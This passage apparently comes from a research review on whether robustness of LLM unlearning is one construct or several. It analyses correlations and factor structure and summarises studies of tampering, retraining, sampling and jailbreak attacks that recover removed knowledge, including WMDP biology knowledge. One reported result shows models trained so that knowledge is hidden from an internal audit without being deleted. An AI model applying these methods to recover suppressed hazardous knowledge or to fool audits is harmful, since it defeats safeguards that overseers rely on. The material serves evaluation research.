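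Differences in reliability can distort a matrix. If the free-text scores are noisier than the multiple-choice scores, correlations between the two formats fall, and the method seems to matter more than it does. Shared errors can raise correlations. If a forget score and a relearning score use the same 40 questions, a few unusually easy ones can raise or lower both scores for the same model. Campbell and Fiske add that correlations shrink when the sample covers a narrow range of scores. If every model in the sample scores close to zero on the forgotten questions, most of the remaining differences may be noise.

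Whether a true correlation slightly below 1 matters depends on how the scores are used. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analyzed the answers of 1,000 open models to MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. After correction for unreliability, scores on the science and mathematics questions correlated at 0.977 with scores on the rest. A separate statistical model, which assumed one ability for each group of questions, put the correlation between the two abilities at 0.965, with practically no chance that it was above 0.99. It also predicted unseen answers better than a model with one ability. The two abilities share about 93% of their variation, but someone who picked the top 50 models by overall score would still miss about 22% of the top 50 in science and mathematics. Similarly, a removal test could be nearly redundant for ranking removal methods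 in general and still affect which method is chosen as the best.

### Common factors and method factors

Factor analysis turns these comparisons into an explicit model. It assumes that a few unobserved variables, called common factors, produce the correlations among many scores. In the notation of Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*,

x = Lf + e,

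where x is the list of a model's test scores, f is its standing on the factors, L holds the loadings (how strongly each factor affects each score) and e is whatever is specific to each test, including error. In an exploratory analysis, the software estimates every loading. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher sets some loadings to zero in advance, for example by stating that a retraining score depends only on resistance.

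With one factor and scores on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Four tests can be divided into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs should give the same result each time, because each product contains all four loadings once. In the invented matrix, pairing the tests by trait gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, pairing them by method gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the remaining division gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Because these products differ, one factor cannot produce the correlations in the matrix. In real data the products would differ somewhat by chance even with one factor, so researchers test statistically how well the model fits.

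The natural next step is to add factors for the methods:

score = (trait loading × trait) + (method loading × method) + error.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, apply the same decomposition to language-model metrics and argue that leaderboards with a single score implicitly set the method part to zero. Estimating that part is difficult, however. Two very different sets of values reproduce the invented matrix exactly:

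| | Related traits | Related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each score's variation due to the trait | 60% | 10% |
| Share due to the method | 20% | 70% |
| Share due to error | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation between silence and resistance | 0.83 | 0 |
| Correlation between multiple choice and free text | 0 | 0.71 |

The correlation of 0.7 between the two multiple-choice scores has a different source in each column, and a developer would draw opposite conclusions from them. With related traits, 0.6 × 0.83 comes from the traits and 0.2 from the shared method, so silence and resistance are nearly the same property and a single test might be enough. With related methods, all 0.7 comes from the method, so silence and resistance are unrelated, and the scores mostly reflect something the two formats share, such as general damage that makes a model bad at answering any question.

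The mechanical and electrical matrix has the same ambiguity. Philip Vernon, a psychologist, estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation, the verbal or pictorial format for 21–22%, and the subject matter for 11–12%. Campbell and Fiske replied that nobody could interpret the general factor, because it might be practical experience that taught people both subjects, or motivation and familiarity with multiple-choice tests. Only more varied methods and less closely related traits would settle the question. Larger matrices help, but models with both trait and method factors often fail to reach a stable solution, and statisticians still disagree about how to specify them.

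### Why principal components are not common factors

AI researchers often use principal component analysis instead. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, it has no separate term for error. Kearns shows that using it as a model of common factors means assuming that e is zero, and therefore that no test's scores reflect anything specific to that test.

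Suppose three tests correlate with one another at 0.5. A single common factor fully explains the correlations and accounts for 50% of the variation in the scores. The first principal component accounts for 67%, because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test. Principal component analysis produces components even from four uncorrelated tests, each accounting for 25% of the variation.

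A large first component can also occur when the scores measure several traits. In the invented matrix, the first component is the plain average of the four scores and accounts for 70% of the variation. The contrast between multiple choice and free text accounts for another 15%, and the contrast between silence and resistance for 10%. These percentages depend only on the correlations among the scores, so they are the same whether the two traits correlate at 0.83 or not at all. Similarly, in a principal component analysis of attacks on unlearned models, one or two components may summarize the results well even if the attacks measure more than one trait.

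Factor analysis doesn't settle the number of traits either, because the researcher needs a rule for when to stop adding factors. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites two analyses of language-model benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. In Zhu's view, the count depends on the stopping rule as much as on the data.

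### Measures that define an index

All of this assumes that the trait causes the scores. Measures of this kind are called reflective. If removal robustness is a real property of a model, increasing it should raise the model's score on every valid test of it, and scores on those tests should correlate. Dropping one of several good tests makes the measurement less precise but doesn't change the trait being measured.

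By contrast, researchers combine formative measures to define an index. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, that need not correlate. The score can still be valid if a baby has a good heart rate and poor muscle tone.

A developer could define "safe to release" in the same way, as passing a plain-question test, a sampling test and a retraining test. Dropping the retraining test would then change the meaning of the term. Low correlations between the three tests would not count against the definition, and might be a reason to keep all three, since each would catch failures that the others miss. But the developer could not use factor analysis to justify the index, and would have to defend the choice and weight of each test by the harm it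 helps prevent.

Researchers often confuse an index with a measure of an underlying property. Someone who averages several attack results into one "robustness" score has created an index, and needs further evidence to claim that the score measures such a property.

### Results from AI benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues built one of the first full matrices for text-generation metrics. In their data, three experts had rated each news summary from 17 models for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts served as the methods and the four qualities as the traits. Different experts' ratings of the same quality correlated at 0.40 to 0.81. Each expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.71, almost as high as different experts' agreement on coherence, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. A confirmatory analysis with four factors fitted the ratings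 well, but the factors for coherence and relevance were highly correlated, so the good fit did not show that the experts could tell these two qualities apart.

Similarly, an automatic metric's name was a poor guide to what it measured. One metric used GPT-4 to rate coherence, but its scores correlated more strongly with the experts' ratings of fluency and relevance (0.75 for each) than with their ratings of coherence (0.65).

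Desai and colleagues applied the same reasoning on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety concepts such as bias and refusal. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose scores were sensitive to formatting, then compared the model rankings from the other 48. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed weakly. Capability benchmarks agreed well, but those for different capabilities often agreed as well as those for the same capability, so there was little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate traits.

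Some benchmarks seemed to measure something other than what they were meant to. BBQ tests for bias by asking questions that a short passage leaves open, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. A model may fail because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly about the passage.

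Desai and colleagues took the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal and tested whether a shared concept or a shared format better predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they grouped the formats by whether they used a language model as a judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. The existing benchmarks didn't cover every concept in every format, so some of the format effect could come from other differences between them. Sharing a format could also affect the correlation between removal tests. Rybak and colleagues used a judge model to score their adaptive attacks on TOFU, and if a sampling test used the same judge, the two could agree partly for that reason.

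A common factor can also reflect a variable that researchers could have measured directly. Kearns examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language problems. According to Zhu's summary, a plain factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation and tracked the model's parameter count. Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores correlate even between tasks that require different abilities. Removing the part of each score predicted by size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

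Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes the language model's size as a cause of its capabilities and keeps an error term for each task. On measures that penalize complexity, it fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a method based on principal components. But it could not separate ability from format, because all 19 tasks were multiple choice.

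For unlearned models, unlearning strength could play the role of size. Training longer against the forget set may reduce leakage, make relearning slower and damage the model together. A sample that mixed lightly and heavily unlearned models could then produce one large factor, even if two methods applied at equal strength had quite different weaknesses. Adjusting for strength would help reveal those differences, but it would also remove some real variation in robustness if stronger unlearning removes more knowledge.

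Zhu ran two kinds of validity test on the same data and got different results. The data came from a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks. Four of these are economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use software tools. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance.

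In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu's stopping rule kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting every benchmark for release date lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no drop.

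In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small improvement was statistically clear with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better than the average did. The benchmarks therefore seem to measure more than one dimension, but the extra ones don't correspond to economic ability. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors, so the test doesn't show what the economic group adds as a whole.

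Zhu's stopping rule keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than random data of the same size would produce. With each benchmark contributing a variance of 1, the second factor had a variance of 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. A smaller sample raises the threshold, since random scores from a few models often correlate strongly by chance. An analysis may therefore keep only one factor because the sample was too small to detect a second. Even Zhu's 96 configurations left wide uncertainty, and the MUSE study covered only eight unlearning methods.

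## The case for one construct: how much knowledge is left in the model

The simplest explanation for successful attacks on unlearned models is that the knowledge is still there. If so, removal robustness is just the absence of residual knowledge, meaning whatever part of the removed knowledge survives in the model. The tests would then differ only in how much must survive before they detect it. The argument has three steps:

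1. An attack can recover knowledge only if some of it is left.
2. The more is left, the easier it is to recover by every route, including plain questions, repeated sampling, adaptive attack and retraining.
3. Every test therefore measures the same quantity, with different sensitivity.

Step 1 is close to true by definition, provided testers discount lucky guesses and anything the attack itself teaches the model. Step 2 is a claim about how language models work, and it could be false. In symbols, it is

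score on test t = gₜ(m) + error,

where m is the amount left. Each test has its own function gₜ, which may rise steeply, slowly or not at all as m grows, but never falls.

This leaves room for a good deal of disagreement between tests, as three invented models show:

| | Model R | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amount left (m)** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Recovered by plain questions** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
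| **Recovered by 100 samples** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Recovered by retraining** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Plain questions can't separate R from S, and scores on them correlate with retraining scores at only 0.65, even though m determines both. But no two tests rank a pair of models in opposite orders. A reversal too large to be measurement error would count against step 2. This rule holds strictly only for a single fact, because averages over many facts can reverse when leaks are spread across the facts differently in the two models, as happens with repeated sampling.

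Some evidence for step 2 comes from speech models. In *Lost but not erased*, models that had switched from German to another language relearned German faster than control models did. *Lost but not erased* then swapped groups of layers between a model that had lost German and one that had never learned it. The head start shrank most when the earliest layers were swapped, which is where the traces of German were. Residual traces therefore caused the faster relearning, though the experiment covers only one route.

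### Eleven attacks on 65 models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared many routes to the removed knowledge on the same models. They used eight unlearning methods to remove WMDP's biology knowledge from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight copies (checkpoints) at even intervals during each method's training. Adding a model released by other researchers brought the total to 65.

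They then ran 11 attacks. Five were input attacks, which change only the text the model receives. The other six were tampering attacks, which require access to the model's internals. Two of these disturb the activations, one deletes the least important weights (pruning), one trains the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, and two train it on biology papers, one with LoRA and the other by updating every weight.

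The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly, and each method's best checkpoint answered between 24% and 32%. A single training step on 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step on such text could hardly have taught the models that many answers, so they probably still contained much of the knowledge.

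Che and colleagues calculated how much each attack raised each checkpoint's accuracy. Three principal components explained 89% of the variation in these gains. If the attacks were unrelated and their gains varied equally, three components would explain only 27%. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said in a 2025 talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, that the attacks did not seem "completely orthogonal" and appeared to exploit some similar mechanisms.

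Retraining also behaved like a more sensitive version of the input attacks. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology-training attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute contributed another attack, which the researchers outside the institute could not access. Retraining matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

Che and colleagues also tried to predict the most knowledge that any input attack would recover from a model, using the results of a few other attacks. They checked each prediction on an unlearning method left out of the fitting. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the best set of three attacks scored 0.77 when the choice was limited to input attacks and 0.82 when it also included tampering attacks. The improvement is hard to interpret because the larger pool includes every set in the smaller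 one, so its best score could not have been lower.

### What the three components leave open

The three components could total 89% with one large and two small, or with nearly 30% each. The makeup of the largest component matters even more than its size. It separates the two biology-training attacks from the other nine, but it should resemble an average of all 11 attacks if residual knowledge drove all the gains.

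Part of that contrast may come from the calculation. Che and colleagues centered the gains but did not put the attacks on a common scale, so attacks with large and variable gains had more influence, and training on biology papers was especially effective. The correlations between attacks avoid this problem, and they also differ by type of attack. Input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks correlated more weakly and less consistently, both with one another and with input attacks.

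When the researchers grouped attacks by similarity, most clustered with attacks that use similar techniques. Pruning and training on Wikipedia text, however, fell next to the input attacks that don't use gradients (calculations of which changes to the text would help most). Even two forms of training, LoRA and training every weight, resembled each other less than input attacks resembled attacks on the activations.

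A smaller experiment fits the one-quantity account better. Che and colleagues attacked nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. The largest component had the same sign for every attack, and three components explained 96% of the variation. But nine models are very few for such an analysis, and overcoming a refusal may be easier than recovering knowledge that someone has tried to remove.

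Retraining's success on 64 of 65 models is also weaker evidence than it looks. An attack that restores nearly all the removed knowledge will beat weaker attacks even if they exploit a different flaw. After the most effective tampering attack, the best checkpoints from seven removal methods scored between 57% and 71%, compared with 70% for the original model. Retraining therefore gives developers a useful, cautious estimate of what an input attack might recover, but it may not rank models in the same order as input attacks do.

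A gain in accuracy also doesn't measure how much knowledge is left. Suppose a checkpoint from early in unlearning still answers 68% of the questions correctly. Nearly all the knowledge is left, but an attack can add only a few points. A later checkpoint at 26% could gain 40 points. Each of a model's 11 gains is its accuracy after an attack minus the same starting accuracy, so any error in the starting accuracy affects all 11.

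Che and colleagues weighted each model by an unlearning score, which reduced the influence of the early checkpoints. The score is 1 if a model guesses at random on the forgotten subject and keeps its other abilities, and 0 for the original model. The weighting makes the analysis more relevant to models that someone might use, but the gains still don't measure residual knowledge.

The same ambiguity affects *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which compares how much unlearning changed a model's internal structure with how much accuracy a relearning attack restored. The rank correlation across 11 checkpoints was 0.65, but this may largely reflect how much accuracy each checkpoint had lost, rather than a link between a model's internal state and its robustness. Checkpoints that unlearning had barely changed had little accuracy to recover, while two that it had changed substantially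 regained 27 and 30 percentage points.

The larger experiment also scored all 11 attacks on the same multiple-choice benchmark, which can raise correlations. Che and colleagues checked a second biology test, from the UK AI Security Institute, whose scores correlated at 0.64 with WMDP accuracy. They removed the part of those scores that WMDP accuracy predicted and compared the remainder with the gains from tampering. The two correlated only weakly, except for pruning and training on Wikipedia text. If there is a single quantity, it may be specific to a narrow body of knowledge, or even to one set of questions.

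### Stable rankings under repeated sampling

Reisizadeh and colleagues report that changing the temperature, top-p or number of sampled replies almost never changed which unlearning methods leaked most, and that these rankings matched those from greedy decoding. We would expect this if sampling merely detects smaller amounts of the same residual knowledge.

Their published scores at the most random settings largely support this. The rank correlation between leakage at one reply and leakage at 128 replies is 0.96 for the seven unlearning methods on TOFU and 0.90 for the five on MUSE's news articles. One pair of methods swapped ranks on each benchmark, LoUK and BLUR-NPO on TOFU and BLUR-NPO and RULE-NPO on the news articles. On the news articles, BLUR-NPO leaked less than RULE-NPO at one reply (0.12 against 0.15) but more at 128 (0.79 against 0.68). RULE-NPO is the researchers' own method,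 which repeatedly samples the model's replies and adds the leaks to the forget set.

However, these rankings were likely to agree because the measurements are so similar. The scores at one and at 128 replies come from the same 200 replies per question, with the same wording and scorer. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between such similar methods is closer to evidence of reliability than of convergent validity. Greedy decoding is a separate procedure, but it also leaves the question and weights unchanged. Stable rankings across these settings therefore don't show that sampling and retraining would produce similar rankings.

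General damage to a model can also make tests give similar results. On WMDP, NPO's accuracy stayed at 26% for every number of replies and decoding setting, while RMU leaked more as the number of replies grew. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option for "I don't know", the NPO model's answer was that option more than 90% of the time. Without answer choices, the model produced gibberish. It would pass many tests that depend on readable replies, however much knowledge its weights contained.

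Retraining doesn't necessarily show whether a model has lost the targeted knowledge or has been damaged more generally. TAR, a method that trains a model to withstand retraining, was the most robust of the eight that Che and colleagues tested, scoring only 36% after the best attack. But the TAR model scored 0.12 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 0.78 for the original model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* likewise found that checkpoints with large changes in their general processing recovered little because their general behavior had already collapsed. A common factor that looks like residual knowledge may therefore partly reflect general damage to the model.

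### Looking for residual knowledge inside the model

A direct measurement of what is left would be better than inferring it from attacks. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that they train to find a particular kind of information in a model's activations. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used probes to estimate how much the activations reveal about whether a text was in the forget set. They divided this information into two parts:

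information in the original model = information lost + information shared with the unlearned model.

They called the shared part residual knowledge and found that it correlated with models' vulnerability to known attacks that reconstruct the data. However, detecting that a text was in the forget set is different from recovering what it says. A model could react recognizably to questions about Oda Brekkhus even if her birthplace could no longer be recovered from it, so this measure is closer to indistinguishability than to irrecoverability.

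Probes can also detect information that a model never learned from the forget set. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) retrained an image classifier from scratch without one of its ten categories. The new classifier never predicted the missing category, but a probe on its activations correctly identified 77% of that category's images, compared with 94% for the original classifier. With one of 100 categories missing, the probe did better on the retrained classifier (85%) than on the original (75%). Features that a network learns from other images can also separate the missing category, and the probe learns the label from its own training examples. A probe's success is therefore meaningful only when compared with a reference model.

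Lee, Kim and Jo designed the Unlearning Depth Score to make that comparison without training a probe. It uses activation patching, which replaces some of one model's activations with another's to see how the output changes. The tester gives the original, reference and unlearned models a question with its correct answer and considers only the words that contain the fact, such as "Vardø".

The first stage measures what the original model knows that the reference model doesn't. At one layer, the tester replaces the original model's activations with those of the reference model, then lets the original model's remaining layers finish the calculation. The resulting loss is

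Δ₁ = log-probability of the fact before patching − log-probability after patching.

A large Δ₁ means the layer carries knowledge the reference model lacks. The tester measures Δ₁ for every layer and keeps the layers where it is above 0.05.

The second stage repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's activations and gives a second loss, Δ₂. If the knowledge is intact, the original model can still use these activations to produce "Vardø", so Δ₂ is near 0. If it is gone, the loss is about as large as with the reference model. For each layer,

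erasure = Δ₂ ÷ Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

and the score for the fact is

depth = sum of (Δ₁ × erasure) ÷ sum of Δ₁.

Suppose one layer has a Δ₁ of 0.5 and a Δ₂ of 0.1, and another has a Δ₁ of 1.5 and a Δ₂ of 0.9. Their erasures are 0.2 and 0.6, and the depth is (0.1 + 0.9) ÷ (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.5. A model's score is the average depth over all the facts, where 0 means the knowledge is intact and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference model.

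In one check, models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. This shows that the average score tracks the share of facts removed, which is encouraging for measuring how much knowledge is left. But each model had either seen a given fact or not, so the check doesn't show that a score of 0.5 on a single fact means half of it is left.

Lee, Kim and Jo compared the score with 19 other metrics on TOFU. The score was the best at distinguishing 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it. It would put a randomly chosen pair, one from each group, in the right order about 97% of the time, compared with 95% for the truth ratio and 89% for extraction strength.

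They then compressed and retrained 150 models produced by eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they kept only the models that it classified as unlearned and that were at least 80% as useful as the original. The depth score had the best combined stability, 0.93 on a scale where 1 is best. They conclude that a single measurement before any attack can predict whether the knowledge will stay removed, and that practitioners can skip many of the later tests.

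The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. After retraining, the depth score changed about as much as it did for the reference model. This stability is a form of metric robustness. To show that the score predicts removal robustness, a tester would have to measure depth first, then attack the models and check whether the attacks recovered the most answers where removal was shallowest.

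Removal depth also varies between questions put to the same model, which is a problem for the idea that it measures a single amount of remaining knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo examined a model that the IdkNLL method had trained to say "I don't know". Yes-or-no questions had an average depth of 0.62, while every other type, including names, book titles and biographical details, averaged below 0.05. Only 21 of the 361 questions were yes-or-no, but they contributed almost half of the overall average of 0.076. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a "yes" but has no relation to the name of a person or book. If they are right, removal depth depends on how the question relates to the training, as well as on how much of the fact survives.

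### Predicting recovery before an attack

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of predictive test that the depth score lacks, using a different internal measure called J-Access. To compute J-Access, they asked questions that point to a forgotten author without naming the author, and kept only those where the model didn't produce the name. They then translated activations from the model's middle and later layers into words and checked whether part of the name was among the ten most likely. The score is 0 if part of the name appears there as often as in the reference model, and 1 if it appears as often as in the original model.

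They audited 398 unlearned models from the eight methods in Dorna and colleagues' library. For the relearning test, they trained a sample of these models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the reference model the same training, so they could subtract what any model would have learned from it. Models with higher J-Access before the attack recovered more, and faster. This is the best support so far for step 2, because the researchers measured the internal trace before the attack and did not train the models on the authors used in the test.

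But J-Access did not predict which facts would return. If the amount of knowledge left determines how easily a fact comes back, that should hold for individual facts as well as for whole models. Measurement error could explain part of the failure, since a score for one fact is much noisier than an average over many. Another possibility is that J-Access tracks something about the model as a whole, such as how easily training reverses the unlearning method, rather than how much of each fact survives.

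The two internal measures also don't clearly agree. Song and colleagues found that every UNDIAL model they audited had more access than the reference model, with a median J-Access of 0.88. Lee, Kim and Jo report a depth of 0.87 for one UNDIAL model, above the 0.77 threshold that best separated models without the knowledge from models with it. UNDIAL therefore looks like one of the shallowest methods on the first measure and one of the deepest on the second. But the first figure is a median and the second comes from a single configuration in a different set of models, so only a comparison on the same models could show how serious the conflict is.

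### One amount, several routes

The results for individual facts point to a more general weakness in step 2. Two models may have the same amount of knowledge left but differ in how open each route to it is. The formula then becomes

score on test t = gₜ(m × aₜ) + error,

where aₜ is the openness of the route that test t uses. Suppose two models both have half the knowledge left, so m is 0.5. In one, the openness is 0.1 for questions and 0.9 for retraining. In the other, it is 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying by m gives 0.05 and 0.45 for the first model, and 0.20 and 0.25 for the second. The first is more robust to questions and less robust to retraining, although the amount left is identical.

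Che and colleagues' results include a reversal of this kind. The best checkpoints of RMU and of representation rerouting, another method that disturbs internal activity, both answered 26% of the questions correctly before any attack. The most effective input attack raised RMU to 34% and rerouting to 28%, while the most effective tampering attack raised RMU to 57% and rerouting to 66%. This is one pair of checkpoints, so the reversal could be noise, but differences in sensitivity alone would not produce it.

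*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) offers a cleaner case, in which two ways of retraining the same edited model gave opposite results. The researchers suppressed a secret in a small test model, but a probe could still detect it perfectly. Training on the secret brought it back in one step. Training on background text from the same domain did not, and the probability of the secret stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps. The unedited model produced the secret with near certainty after one step on the same background text. The edit therefore blocked recovery through background text but did not remove the trace that the probe detected. Training on the secret is weak evidence of residual knowledge because it shows the model the secret, but the comparison between the edited and unedited models doesn't depend on that training.

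Not every disagreement between tests supports this objection. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared checkpoints from an unlearning method with checkpoints from a modified version of it, matched to have almost identical forget accuracy. After retraining, the modified version had recovered less. The matched scores are consistent with two explanations. The modified version may have left less knowledge in the model, with plain questions too insensitive to show the difference, or it may have left the same amount and made retraining less effective at recovering it.

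Song and colleagues came closer to separating the amount of knowledge left in a model from access to it. They trained models to lower their J-Access scores during unlearning. The scores fell, but the models recovered more after retraining. If the score measured only residual knowledge, lowering it should have removed more of that knowledge. Instead, the training hid the knowledge from the audit without deleting it, so even an internal measurement depends on a form of access that unlearning can block.

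The residual-knowledge argument still holds when m is 0, because no route can then recover anything, however open it is. Complete removal would therefore make a model robust to every attack that doesn't teach it the answer. When some knowledge remains, the amount alone doesn't determine which of two models will better resist a particular attack. Most current models seem to retain some knowledge. Of the 398 that Song and colleagues audited, 85% had more internal access to the forgotten authors than the reference model did, and for 73% the difference was statistically significant.

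## The case for several constructs: different tests find different weaknesses

If two models with the same amount of knowledge left can differ in which attacks recover it, a single figure for robustness hides that difference. Some researchers conclude that resistance to each kind of attack is a property of its own. The argument has four steps:

1. Each unlearning method interferes with particular parts of a model's processing.
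2. Each attack relies on some parts and bypasses others.
3. A method can therefore close one route to the knowledge and leave another open.
4. Resistance on each route is therefore a separate trait, and a test of one cannot replace a test of another.

The recovery tests in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) illustrate step 2, because they exploit different weaknesses. One samples random replies. Another is designed to restore the model's attention to key words in the question, on the assumption that unlearning only reduced it. The third compresses the model by rounding its weights, which can undo small changes. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, both values round to 0.5.

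Compression also provides evidence for step 3. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compressed two models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The NPO model's score on forgotten material rose from 2 to 30, while the RMU model's fell from 24 to 8. Its score on material it was supposed to keep also fell, from 60 to 26, so compression probably damaged that model. For models that had unlearned WMDP's biology, compression changed scores on forgotten material by no more than one percentage point.

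*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that many unlearning methods change a model's activations mainly along their dominant directions, and that retraining easily reverses these changes, while changes along minor directions mostly survive. A model could therefore pass tests that only question it, yet regain the removed knowledge when someone trains it further.

Step 4 needs a different kind of evidence, because it concerns how resistance to one attack varies with resistance to another across many models.

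### When NPO and SimNPO change places

Rybak and colleagues base their case on two unlearning methods, NPO and SimNPO, whose forget scores on WMDP's biology questions were 0.73 and 0.75 (higher means more forgetting). They also retrained both models for 1,000 steps on a small amount of the forgotten material, and the recovery curves had similar shapes. But the adaptive search recovered 60% of the answers from the NPO model and only 33% from the SimNPO model.

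On TOFU, the order reversed, with leakage of 36.25% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO. Rybak and colleagues describe the two methods' forget scores on TOFU as broadly similar, though SimNPO did somewhat better on word overlap (0.65 against 0.61) and much better on the probability score (0.94 against 0.71). SimNPO therefore looked more forgetful on plain questions but leaked more under adversarial prompts. They conclude that robustness to adversarial prompts is "an orthogonal metric" to established metrics.

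In statistics, two orthogonal measures have a correlation of zero. Comparing two models can't show this, because a straight line always passes through two points, so the correlation is exactly 1 or −1 unless the models tie on one of the measures.

Two methods with similar forget scores can often differ widely in adaptive recovery even when the two measures are strongly correlated. Suppose the measures correlate at 0.8 and follow a normal distribution. Among methods with the same forget score, the standard deviation of recovery would still be √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times its overall value. The recovery rates of the six methods that Rybak and colleagues tested on WMDP have a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. With that overall spread, two methods with equal forget scores would differ in recovery by at least 27 points, the gap between NPO and SimNPO, more than a fifth of the time.

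The reversal between benchmarks has several possible causes. The WMDP models had 8 billion parameters and the TOFU models 1 billion. The benchmarks also differ in the knowledge removed, the answer format and the scorer. Within each benchmark, random sampling ranked the two methods in the same order as the adaptive search:

| Share of answers recovered | WMDP, NPO | WMDP, SimNPO | TOFU, NPO | TOFU, SimNPO |
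|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain question** | 25% | 22% | 4.75% | 2% |
| **10 random replies** | 32% | 22% | 7.25% | 18.5% |
| **1,000 random replies** | 44% | 26% | 18.75% | 45.25% |
| **Adaptive search** | 60% | 33% | 36.25% | 60% |

On TOFU, SimNPO leaked less than NPO on a plain question but more than twice as much over ten replies. This reversal could come from a difference in how the leaks were spread across the questions, as it did for the invented Models A and B. These results therefore give little reason to treat resistance to adaptive search and resistance to sampling as separate traits, although the search recovered more.

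Changing only the starting model may change which removal method is more robust. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, also removed WMDP's biology knowledge, then recorded the highest accuracy achieved by any of several attacks, including jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce what its training suppresses. On Llama-3-8B, NPO was more robust than SimNPO, with the attacks reaching 54% accuracy after NPO and 60% after SimNPO. The order reversed on Zephyr-7B, where they reached 52% after NPO and 41% after SimNPO. However, SimNPO had removed less from Zephyr before the attacks, leaving 46% accuracy on plain questions compared with NPO's 25%.

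Diamant and colleagues also report a cleaner contrast, between RMU and SimNPO on Llama-3-8B. The two models answered 25% and 26% of the plain questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Under attack, RMU's accuracy rose only to 28%, while SimNPO's rose to 60%. General damage doesn't explain the gap, because the two models scored similarly on general knowledge (40% and 37%) and on safe questions about closely related biology (26% and 29%, down from 100% in the original model).

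This is good evidence that a forget score doesn't determine resistance to attack. But RMU may simply have left less knowledge in the model, because plain questions can't distinguish between two models that both score at chance.

### Families with different weaknesses

Testing many methods against at least two attacks that separate them would make a stronger case. Fan and colleagues sorted 12 methods into three families and tested them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP's biology questions. Divergence-driven methods, such as GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, push the model's word predictions away from the original model's. Representation methods, such as RMU, disturb the model's activations. Rejection methods train the model to decline to answer.

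The researchers attacked the models' weights in two ways. In-domain relearning trained each model on passages from the forget set for 100 steps of four passages each. Out-of-domain fine-tuning trained it on unrelated tasks, such as solving mathematics problems and judging the sentiment of film reviews, for 250 steps of 32 examples each. They also ran a jailbreak that uses gradients to search for text to add to the question.

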